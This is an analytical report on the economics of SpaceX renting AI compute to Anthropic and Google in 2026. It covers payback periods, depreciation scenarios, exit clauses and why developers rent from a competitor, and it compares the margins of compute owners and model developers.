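His example was the $6.7 billion of business SpaceX had just signed, to be paid over six months starting in October. At Google's price, that would rent about 134,000 GPUs, which would cost $9.3 billion to buy and install. Six months of rent would therefore repay about 70% of that cost, and SpaceX would need a renewal or another customer to recover the rest.

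By the same method, the 110,000 GPUs Google rents cost about $7.7 billion. Google must pay $5.5 billion at the full rate before it can leave in the spring of 2027, which is again about 70% of the cost.

Payback is much slower for the whole AI division. Compute rentals brought in about $5.8 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year. At that rate, rental revenue would take two and a half years to match the $58.8 billion that SpaceX had spent. The comparison is unfavourable to SpaceX because some of the chips were new and it uses others for Grok. Once Anthropic and Google pay in full, their fees will total $48 billion a year, which would cut the period to about 15 months, although SpaceX will have spent more by then.

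### Morningstar's payback of two months

Morningstar estimated a far shorter payback period of under a month for the Anthropic contract, or 2.2 months if construction cost twice what SpaceX had disclosed. The estimate is based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II, which Morningstar describes as about a quarter of the industry benchmark.

That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. A megawatt of nameplate capacity holds about 500 GPUs, so $2.7 million would be only $5,400 per GPU, including its share of the building, while Nvidia's data centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A benchmark of around $11 million per megawatt is also a normal price for a building with power and cooling but no computers.

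Morningstar's two results don't quite agree either, since half of 2.2 months is slightly more than a month. The 2.2 months implies that Anthropic was renting about 510 megawatts. At $35 million per megawatt, that capacity cost nearly $18 billion, and Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would take 14 months to repay it before running costs. (The table gives 18 months because it assumes newer chips, which need more power, so that fewer fit into a gigawatt.)

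Constructing the building at a quarter of the normal price is an achievement, but it does little to shorten the payback period if the building accounts for less than a tenth of the investment. SpaceX's advantage would have to come from getting chips early and putting them to use sooner than other companies.

### Musk's $30 to $50 per watt

On the August call, an analyst asked Musk whether SpaceX could keep charging high prices. Musk said Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, would bring in "somewhere between $30 and $50" per watt, stressing that this was only a guess. He didn't give a period, but he most likely meant a year. At that rate, the 13 gigawatts he expects by the end of 2027 would bring in $390 billion to $650 billion a year, which overlaps with the annual revenue rate of $500 billion to $1 trillion that he forecast in October for the same date.

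Google has agreed to pay a fee at the top of Musk's range, equal to $50 per watt a year at 2 kilowatts per GPU. Anthropic's first contract works out to about $29 per watt a year, based on Morningstar's estimate of the capacity it covers.

SpaceX's average is much lower. In the third quarter its whole AI division, including Grok, Cursor and advertising, took in revenue at an annual rate of about $18 per installed watt. To reach even $30, SpaceX would have to rent out most of its idle chips or earn much more from its own products. Musk's range applies to a well-rented new chip, so multiplying it by all the gigawatts SpaceX plans to build gives too high a forecast.

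### Profit after depreciation

A payback period does not measure how long a chip keeps earning afterwards. The next table shows the yearly operating profit for one gigawatt if the $35 billion is charged against profit over three, four or six years. For simplicity, the buildings are written off over the same period as the chips, although the buildings will last much longer. Interest would reduce profit by another $2.0 billion a year in every case.

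| Rental price | Three-year life | Four-year life | Six-year life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's contract | $33.5 billion | $36.4 billion | $39.3 billion |
| $30 per watt | $13.3 billion | $16.3 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Half of Google's price | $8.4 billion | $11.3 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Anthropic's first contract | $6.4 billion | $9.3 billion | $12.2 billion |

The rental price matters more than the life of the chip. Doubling the life from three years to six adds $5.8 billion a year, while halving Google's price takes away $25 billion.

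With a four-year life, a new gigawatt breaks even at a rent of $3.61 per GPU-hour, which covers $15.8 billion a year in depreciation, running costs and interest. A three-year life raises the break-even rent to $4.27 and a six-year life lowers it to $2.94. The rent could therefore fall more than two-thirds below Google's price before a new gigawatt stopped making money. But $3.61 is slightly more than the median advertised price of an H100 in October. If today's new chips fall to the H100's present price within a couple of years, SpaceX will be losing money on them by this measure, though not if they have already repaid their cost.

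The H100 is also the best evidence that chips can last. Nvidia introduced it in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for it four years later. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports from Nvidia's November earnings call that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at twice the original price. DoNews labels the article as machine-generated, so the exact multiple may be wrong. A four-year life looks reasonable while chips are scarce, but the H100 hasn't yet been tested in a market where newer chips are plentiful.

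Profits as high as those in the top row of the table rarely last. They encourage other companies to build data centres, and they give Nvidia a reason to charge more for its chips. Musk said in August that SpaceX would build exclusively on Nvidia hardware, which leaves it more exposed to a price increase.

### Three outcomes with Anthropic

Anthropic could leave by the end of June 2027. The capacity it rents is worth modelling separately because Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month, more than three times as much as Google.

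The size of that capacity is uncertain. The first contract covered about half a gigawatt, and the additions since then could total 0.4 to 1.0 gigawatts. If the total is 1.2 gigawatts, then at the costs above the hardware cost $42 billion, and the annual costs are $6 billion for operation, $2.5 billion for interest and $10.5 billion for depreciation over four years. The table shows the year from July 2027 to June 2028.

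| What happens | Rent | Cash after running costs and interest | Profit after depreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic stays at the same price | $37.2 billion | $28.7 billion | $18.2 billion |
| Anthropic stays at half the price | $18.6 billion | $10.1 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Anthropic leaves, and new tenants pay the old price after six months | $18.6 billion | $10.1 billion | −$0.4 billion |
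| Anthropic leaves, and new tenants pay half the price after six months | $9.3 billion | $0.8 billion | −$9.7 billion |

Six months without a tenant would cost SpaceX as much in that year as a 50% discount, but the discount would continue after the vacancy ended. SpaceX should therefore let a tenant leave rather than accept half the rent if it has plenty of other customers, and accept the offer if it doubts it can find another. Anthropic could benefit from its exit clause without leaving, because a credible threat to give notice would be enough to reopen price negotiations.

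Even the worst case covers electricity, staff and interest, so SpaceX wouldn't need cash from Starlink to keep these data centres open. But it would recover almost none of their cost. If the capacity were 1.5 gigawatts instead of 1.2, the half-price case would lose about $5 billion. At 0.95 gigawatts, it would produce a profit of about $3.6 billion.

By the earliest exit dates, Anthropic will have paid between $25 billion and $34 billion. After perhaps $5 billion of running costs, SpaceX would have recovered between half and 70% of the $42 billion. If Anthropic left then, SpaceX would have to recover well over $10 billion from other customers, using chips between several months and a few years old.

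SpaceX could also take the chips back for its own products. Musk said in October that Grok Bot, SpaceX's AI agent, might end up using most of the company's AI compute. According to Tiarsmith, Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users that month, more than twice as many as a month before. It can put idle machines to use long before it can replace Anthropic's rent of $3.1 billion a month, which would require each of those users to pay almost $3,900 a month.

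### Which outcome is likeliest?

The evidence favours renewal at a similar or higher price in the first half of 2027. Musk said in October that SpaceX could "rent out our compute several times over" and that contracts were "renewing at higher dollars per watt". He has an obvious interest in saying so, so customers' behaviour is better evidence. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about two and a half times its original fee.

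Market prices also support this. According to DoNews, Nvidia said the B300's rental price had risen more than 60% since its launch and that cloud providers were running at full capacity. Nvidia profits from talk of scarcity, but EconoTimes also reported a rise, of 4.7% for the B200 in the last week of November. The B300 fell 5.7% that week, so even in a shortage these prices can move several per cent within a week.

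A shortage of memory chips is one reason new supply can't catch up quickly. Every AI processor needs fast memory beside it, and Musk said in August that memory output was growing about 20% a year while demand was growing 200% or more, though the demand figure is a loose estimate. If he is broadly right, the shortage will limit how many GPUs SpaceX's rivals can install, which will help SpaceX keep its rents up, but it will also make SpaceX's next chips more expensive. DoNews reports that the factories making Gigabyte's and Asus's consumer graphics cards raised prices on some models in November, a weak sign that costs are already rising.

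Cheaper AI could raise or lower demand for computing power. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the cost of generating a token had fallen almost 60% since May and that this had led customers to use more computing power. That happens if token use more than doubles when the price halves. If token use grows more slowly, customers need fewer GPUs and stop renting the oldest ones first.

Rents are much more likely to fall over a longer period. Most of Anthropic's computing commitments are with other suppliers, and it will need SpaceX less as those suppliers deliver. The same high rents have led other companies to build data centres. If AI shares fell as they did in the autumn of 2026 and the fall lasted, SpaceX's tenants would find it harder to pay, because AI developers pay part of their rent with investors' money. SpaceX would find it harder to borrow at the same time.

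A 50% fall in rents would therefore be surprising by the middle of 2027, but not by 2029. Chips that SpaceX installed in 2026 have a good chance of repaying their cost before then, but those it installs at the end of 2027 would still have most of their working lives ahead of them.

### The $100 billion target

In August, SpaceX forecast that its revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion in December, which investors can soon check. Musk said SpaceX would reach this rate if it "basically did nothing", and Johnsen said in October that the company was still on track.

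To meet the target, SpaceX needs $8.3 billion of revenue in December. It averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter, an annual rate of $58 billion, so revenue has to rise by about 70%. The table gives estimates of how much of that increase is already foreseeable.

| Source of revenue | Monthly average, third quarter | Estimate for December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
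| Google, at the full fee | Unknown, included below | $0.9 billion |
| Cursor | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Starlink's division | $1.75 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Everything else | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $4.9 billion | $7.9 billion |

The Starlink estimate assumes the division keeps growing as fast as it did between the second and third quarters. The Cursor estimate applies its third-quarter daily rate to a full month. The table holds "everything else" flat, but that category included Google's reduced fee, so the table counts the fee twice.

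That total is an annual rate of about $95 billion. To reach the target, SpaceX would need another $0.4 billion in December from other tenants, Grok, advertising or rocket launches, which is possible for a company growing this fast. Reaching it depends mainly on how quickly SpaceX can install chips for Anthropic. If the additional capacity arrives in January instead of December, the rate would be about $78 billion.

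Reaching the target would not mean that SpaceX earns $100 billion over the following year, because nearly half of December's revenue would come from two tenants that can leave in the spring. The Information was sceptical of the target in August, noting that SpaceX had taken in only $12.5 billion in the first half of the year.

### Paying for 10 gigawatts

In August, Musk said the company would have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, and he later raised that forecast to 13. If the company ends 2026 with 2.75 gigawatts, the middle of its forecast, it would have to add 7.25 gigawatts to reach 10. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $254 billion, and reaching 13 would cost about $359 billion.

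Analysts don't seem to expect spending on that scale. Gerut cites forecasts that SpaceX's capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in the 2028 financial year. Even the 2028 amount would pay for less than 6 gigawatts, and some of it is for Starlink. Tiarsmith reports that analysts expect revenue of $315 billion in 2028, well below the annual rate Musk expects for 2027. So the analysts are assuming fewer gigawatts than Musk, lower rents, or both.

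Electricity is less likely to stop Musk than money or chips. When an analyst on the August call asked how sure SpaceX was of its permits, chips and gas turbines, Musk said it was planning projects with 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for the end of 2027. He expected about 15 gigawatts to be ready, because perhaps a quarter would be late. He wants more power than his GPUs can use, which makes sense when the chips cost so much more than the buildings. Power would limit a 10-gigawatt plan only if local opposition or slow permits delayed half of these projects.

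SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It could also reinvest its rent, but the full fees from Anthropic and Google would leave only about $41 billion a year after running costs, enough to buy a little over one gigawatt of capacity. The rest would have to come from new tenants, Starlink, new shares or loans. The analysts Gerut cites expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, which would cost about $20 billion a year in interest at the rate on its June bonds.

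Those bonds have an average life of 11.7 years, two or three times as long as the chips are likely to earn a good rent. SpaceX therefore won't have to repay most of the money soon after a fall in prices, but it could still be paying for chips it has already scrapped.

A fall in rent costs more as the fleet grows. In August, SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and a one-dollar fall in the hourly rent per GPU would have cost it about $6 billion a year if it rented out all its GPUs. The same fall would cost a business with 10 gigawatts, or about 5 million GPUs, $44 billion a year. Investors already showed some concern in August, when SpaceX's shares fell as much as 11% after the second-quarter results, according to The Next Web.

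## Why do Anthropic and Google rent from a competitor?

Anthropic and Google have more customers than their own computing capacity can serve, and SpaceX could supply chips sooner than they could install more themselves. Anthropic depends on SpaceX far more than Google does. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's chips apparently accounted for about half of Anthropic's computing costs.

Anthropic was already buying from competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have their own AI models, and all three have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

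### How Anthropic ran short of chips

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at its latest pace of sales, was $9 billion at the end of 2025. By early May it was more than $30 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, and Fortune (2026) reports that it reached $47 billion that month.

Anthropic had ordered most of its capacity well before these customers arrived. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that computing and infrastructure cost the company about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of revenue a year later. Anthropic says this is because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had committed to in advance. This helped its finances but left it with too few chips for its customers. In May, the research firm IDC (2026) noted that Anthropic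 had less committed capacity than OpenAI.

Anthropic dealt with the shortage by limiting how much people could use Claude. Its coding tool, Claude Code, caps what a subscriber can do in any five-hour period, and the company lowered the caps further at busy times. On 6 May it announced the SpaceX deal together with three changes, set out in Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*:

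- It doubled Claude Code's five-hour caps for its Pro, Max and Team plans and for businesses that pay per employee.
- It stopped lowering the caps at busy times for Pro and Max subscribers.
- It let programmers who connect their own software to its Opus models send far more requests.

The changes took effect that day, although Anthropic expected to get all of Colossus 1 only "within the month". Anthropic credited the higher limits partly to its other recent computing deals.

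Anthropic said that Colossus 1 would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same on stage, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Answering subscribers' prompts is inference, which suits Colossus 1.

Doubling a subscriber's cap doesn't raise the monthly fee, so Anthropic gained little money directly from the first two changes. In the first nine months of 2026, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, compared with $26.3 billion from customers who pay by use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But Anthropic manages its computing power "as a single, fungible pool", according to its prospectus, quoted in Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).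 If Anthropic serves subscribers with SpaceX's chips, it can use other chips for training or for customers who pay by the token.

Anthropic's other deals were larger but slower. Amazon had agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, a chip company, would start to arrive in 2027. SpaceX offered only about 0.3 gigawatts at Colossus 1, but Anthropic could use it within weeks.

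### What the speed cost Anthropic

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show how expensive this capacity was. The figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
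| Those costs per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating income | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also cited $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss overstates the effect of expensive computing power.

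The adjusted margin is a better guide because it leaves out the donation charges and share-based pay. It fell by four percentage points, mostly because of the short-term capacity, but adjusted profit still rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Anthropic was earning less on each sale but making more sales. (The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.)

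These figures also give a rough estimate of how much extra Anthropic paid. If computing had still cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the third-quarter bill would have been about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it was. If the short-term contracts account for the whole difference, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for capacity that would have cost about $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, a premium of about 50%. The true premium could be higher, because Anthropic said its use of computing power became more efficient during the quarter. It could be lower if Anthropic used more of its chips for research that hasn't produced revenue yet.

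### SpaceX beside Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes reports that half of this falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

The table lists the largest suppliers for which Rijo gives an amount. The yearly averages for Google, Amazon and Microsoft assume equal payments from October 2026, and the Broadcom average assumes five-year leases.

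| Supplier | Commitment | Lasts until | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom, leased equipment | $161.2 billion | Not given | About $32 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | About $37 billion at the full fee |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | About $16 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | About $11 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | About $6 billion |

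Anthropic also buys from smaller companies. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put Anthropic's commitment to the internet company Akamai at about $11.6 billion.

SpaceX's share of Anthropic's current spending is much larger than its share of these future commitments. Anthropic apparently paid SpaceX roughly $5.0 billion in the third quarter, just over half of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs. Its payments to SpaceX rose by roughly $3.5 billion from the previous quarter, which accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in those costs.

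From December, Anthropic will pay SpaceX the full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even if its other computing costs don't rise, Anthropic will need about $24 billion of revenue a quarter, 44% more than in the third quarter, to keep its total computing and infrastructure costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

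### Why Google needs someone else's chips

Google's reasons are less obvious, because it designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and sells them to other companies, including Anthropic. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells* (Jander, 2026). The SpaceX rent, about $11 billion a year, is roughly 5.5% of that.

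Google says demand grew before its new data centres were ready. In June a spokesperson said the company wanted "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its AI agent platform for businesses, because demand had been "even higher than we expected", according to PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay SpaceX $920 Million Monthly for AI Compute*. Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* quotes the company calling the deal "a short-term, timely agreement".

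Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the July earnings call that the company would use more outside capacity as a "bridging strategy" while it built its own, and warned of "modest margin pressure" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the call, management said that TPUs go first to developing its most advanced AI and that outside capacity helps it serve large customers. So even a company with a huge supply of chips can run short for its customers if it puts its own research first.

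Google's sales support this explanation. Cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and doubled to $31 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In July, Google Cloud also had $514 billion in unfilled orders.

Google's spending doesn't relieve the shortage immediately, because the company pays for some equipment and buildings long before customers can use them. Much of the 2026 spending also comes late in the year. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion between October and December to meet its plan, after a record $51.4 billion in the previous quarter.

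Other explanations are plausible but have less support:

- **Customers who want Nvidia chips.** Programmers have to adapt software written for Nvidia GPUs before it will run on TPUs, so some cloud customers may insist on GPUs. That would explain why Google rented this kind of chip, but Google named Gemini Enterprise as the reason. It isn't clear whether Gemini itself runs on the SpaceX machines.
- **Construction delays.** Late data centres would create a need for bridge capacity, but so would unexpectedly high demand at data centres that opened on time. Google has mentioned only tight supply and high demand.
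- **Google's stake in SpaceX.** Google owns SpaceX shares and signed the contract a week before they began trading. Fortune (2026) attributes most of Google's $98 billion net gain in the second quarter to its investments, chiefly SpaceX. A large new customer helped SpaceX's share sale, so Google had a financial interest in the deal. But there is no evidence that this was its reason for renting, and its wider plan to use outside capacity suggests that the shortage was real.

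The price also suggests that Google doesn't want to keep these chips for the whole contract. The full contract costs $30.4 billion, while buying 110,000 GPUs and running them for 33 months would cost about $11 billion by the previous section's estimates. If Google leaves at the first opportunity, it will have paid a reasonable price for several months of scarce capacity, but this rate would be very expensive for almost three years.

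### Building or renting

Renting computing power is faster than building a large data centre, which usually takes one to three years because the developer needs land, permits, a power supply and cooling before it can install any chips. xAI built its first cluster much faster because it started with an existing building. The wait for rented capacity depends on how much the owner has available. Anthropic expected to have Colossus 1 within a month, while Google agreed to wait almost four months for its full order.

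Suppose an AI developer has enough demand to fill another 100,000 GPUs. Its own chips would cost $4 per GPU-hour, including purchase, power and interest, but would take 18 months to arrive. It can rent similar chips now for $10, a premium of $6. Support, sales fees and other costs of serving customers add $2 per GPU-hour.

If customers pay $14 per GPU-hour, the developer would make $8 an hour on its own chips. Since this profit is larger than the $6 premium, renting leaves it with $2. Renting stops paying when the profit on its own chips would be equal to the premium:

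| Customers pay per GPU-hour | Profit on own chips | Rental premium | Profit on rented chips | Total over 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $14 | $8 | $6 | $2 | $2.6 billion |
| $12 | $6 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
| $11 | $5 | $6 | −$1 | −$1.3 billion |

A developer makes a higher profit on its own chips, but it has to wait 18 months for them. Without renting, it would have to turn customers away during that time. It can rent until its own chips arrive and then move its customers over.

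A developer might even accept the $1.3 billion loss in the last row if renting keeps customers who would otherwise switch to a competitor for good. Those customers would bring in $4.4 billion a year once the cheaper chips arrive, so the developer would then recover the loss in less than four months. But if they would have come back anyway, the developer would have taken the loss for nothing.

Anthropic's figures suggest that renting has been worth the cost so far. In the second quarter, the company had about $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of computing costs. At a 50% premium, the same computing power would cost $1.50, leaving 58 cents for the other costs of serving customers. These averages include chips used for training, so a chip used only to serve paying customers probably earns more.

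The next quarter's results were less favorable. Computing costs rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.26 of additional revenue per additional dollar of computing. Some of that revenue would have come without the extra chips, because Anthropic also released better models. But some of the chips may have gone to training, which would raise revenue only later.

### Limiting the dependence on SpaceX

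Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term capacity through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the sites and power, and Anthropic will lease the chips, although *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. Anthropic is therefore choosing mainly between short and long leases, and will own little of the hardware in either case.

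Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier that Anthropic drops, because it is expensive and easy to leave. This is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic has to find other chips first. Its software can move work between chips made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier, but only if the others have spare machines.

SpaceX can also end the contracts on 90 days' notice, and it might do so before Anthropic has found a replacement. The enlarged agreements reduced this risk by delaying the first possible notice. But about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or include a right to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that nearly all of this money falls due after September 2027, months after SpaceX could end the contracts.

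Losing SpaceX's computing capacity could force Anthropic to bring back tighter usage limits. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $37 billion a year, which at a 50% premium buys capacity that would cost about $25 billion on long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to pay its committed long-term suppliers about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. On these figures, SpaceX would supply roughly a third of the combined capacity.

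Replacement capacity could also arrive late. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers rely on borrowed money to buy chips, and that capacity it has contracted for "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend entirely on AI data centres. He benefits if SpaceX's smaller competitors look unreliable, but if he is right, Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer.

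Anthropic's prospectus also describes the risk that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini, or learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete with it. Both risks apply to SpaceX too, since it sells Grok and can see how much capacity Anthropic orders. Anthropic can limit what each supplier learns by spreading its work among several, but this doesn't limit the damage if the largest one leaves.

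Long contracts reduce the risk of losing capacity but make it harder to cut costs if sales fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for its computing power, under some contracts even for capacity it doesn't use, while its customers can leave at any time. EconoTimes reports that $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could survive a bad year, but it couldn't easily cut its costs. The exit clause in the SpaceX contracts therefore helps Anthropic too, and part of the premium pays for it.

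Google depends on SpaceX much less than Anthropic does. The 110,000 GPUs it rents from SpaceX use about 0.2 gigawatts of power, and it is also adding its own data centres and using other suppliers. If SpaceX ended the contract, Google could move some of its TPUs from researchers to customers, though this would slow its own AI development.

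## Is it more profitable to own computing power or a leading model?

In the autumn of 2026, neither was very profitable. SpaceX's AI division and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs and has no leading model, each kept about 6 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating income. Anthropic lost 3 cents on each dollar, and OpenAI lost more than a dollar. Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, kept 67 cents.

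Several commentators took SpaceX's turn as a sign that computing power is the better thing to own. Morningstar argued in May that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, Anthropic would be the company least likely to rent Grok's servers, so the data centres must be valuable whatever model runs on them. Krietzberg's *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* quotes Tejas Dessai, a research director at the fund company Global X, who thought the "race to model development might already be over" and saw more opportunity in infrastructure. Alberto's *Elon Musk, Kingmaker* compares Musk to a player who can't win a game but can still decide who does, and adds that spare GPUs are good business in a shortage.

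The strong version of this claim is that whoever owns scarce computing power makes money whichever developer has the best model.

### A model with three numbers

Suppose Anthropic can earn *a* dollars from an hour on one GPU, after its other costs of serving customers but before paying for the chip. SpaceX can earn *g* dollars by using the same hour for Grok, and the rent for that hour is *p*. Both companies gain from the rental if *a* > *p* > *g*. Anthropic gains *a* − *p* and SpaceX gains *p* − *g*, so their combined gain is *a* − *g*, whatever the rent.

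The rent under Anthropic's first contract was $5.27 per GPU-hour. A generous estimate of Grok's revenue is $1.80 per GPU-hour. It assumes that SpaceX needed only 150,000 GPUs to earn the $594 million that Grok, X subscriptions and data brought in during the second quarter, and it ignores costs. Grok has few paying users for the number of chips it uses. Krietzberg cites a spring 2026 survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174% paid for Grok and 6% paid for ChatGPT.

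The estimate for Anthropic is the least certain. Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar of computing costs in the second quarter. If a GPU-hour on a long-term contract costs it about $3.50, which is SpaceX's price without the estimated 50% premium, it takes in about $7.30 from that hour, or perhaps $7.00 after support and sales costs.

With these numbers the two companies gain $5.20 per GPU-hour, of which SpaceX gets $3.47 and Anthropic $1.73. Over a month on 325,000 GPUs, that is about $820 million for SpaceX and $410 million for Anthropic. A different rent would divide the same $5.20 differently:

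| Rent per GPU-hour | Market | Anthropic's gain | SpaceX's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | Many owners have idle chips | $4.50 | $0.70 |
| $3.61 | Anyone can get new chips at cost | $3.39 | $1.81 |
| $5.27 | Anthropic's first contract | $1.73 | $3.47 |
| $6.50 | Several developers want the last chips | $0.50 | $4.70 |

The rent can't stay above $7.00 an hour, because Anthropic would lose money, or below $1.80, because SpaceX would do better using the chips for Grok. Between those limits, the rent depends on each side's alternatives. Anthropic won't pay more than another supplier charges for chips available immediately, and SpaceX won't accept less than another tenant would pay. In a shortage, Anthropic has few other suppliers and SpaceX has many other possible tenants, so SpaceX gets most of the gain.

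SpaceX's gain in the table is only what it earns from renting out the chips beyond what it would earn by using them for Grok. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would be right to rent out chips it already owned, but it would not recover the full cost of buying and running them, since a new data centre needs about $3.61 to break even.

The rental therefore proves that *a* is larger than *g*, so a chip is worth more to Anthropic than it is when used for Grok. It doesn't prove that owning the chip is more profitable than owning Claude, because the rent comes out of what Claude earns. If every developer's model earned as little per hour as Grok, nobody could keep paying SpaceX $5.27. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but they do so because they expect the model to earn more later.

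The model also leaves out what SpaceX had to spend on chips, and Anthropic on years of research, to get into this position. Company accounts include both costs.

### What the companies earned

The table compares two companies that mainly supply AI computing power to others, SpaceX's AI division, two developers that mostly rent it, one company that does both, and Nvidia. CoreWeave's figures come from Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). Those for Oracle, an older software company that now builds data centres for AI developers, come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) and CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026). OpenAI's results are from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Alphabet's are from Gerut, and Nvidia's are from NVIDIA.

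The quarters ended on 30 September, except Oracle's (August) and Nvidia's (25 October). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Revenue | Operating margin | Capital expenditure | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | $3.7 billion | 6% | $37 billion to $39 billion planned for 2026 | Debt of $46.9 billion |
| Oracle | $19.3 billion | 24% (net profit) | $28.5 billion | Free cash flow of −$5.4 billion |
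| SpaceX, AI division | $7.6 billion | 6% | $16.4 billion | Free cash flow of about −$11 billion (estimate) |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −3% | $0.5 billion in the first half of 2026 | $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −109% (adjusted) | Not published | Not published |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | 32% | $51.4 billion | Free cash flow of −$9.1 billion |
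| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 67% | Low, since suppliers make its chips | Returned $28.1 billion to shareholders |

CoreWeave is the best test of the claim that owning computing power is more profitable than owning a leading model, because it has neither a leading model nor a rocket business. Its revenue grew 168% in a year, yet it paid $846 million in interest, four times its operating income, and lost $709 million. CoreWeave reported that in the previous quarter its adjusted EBITDA was 59% of revenue but its adjusted operating income was only 5%, mostly because of depreciation.

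CoreWeave should have made more money than this during a shortage. It probably hasn't partly because it sold much of its capacity in advance. Its signed contracts are worth $132.5 billion, about nine years of revenue at the current pace. They protect CoreWeave if rents fall, but probably prevent it from charging those customers more while rents are rising. SpaceX's 90-day exits give it less protection if rents fall, but probably let it charge more sooner when they rise.

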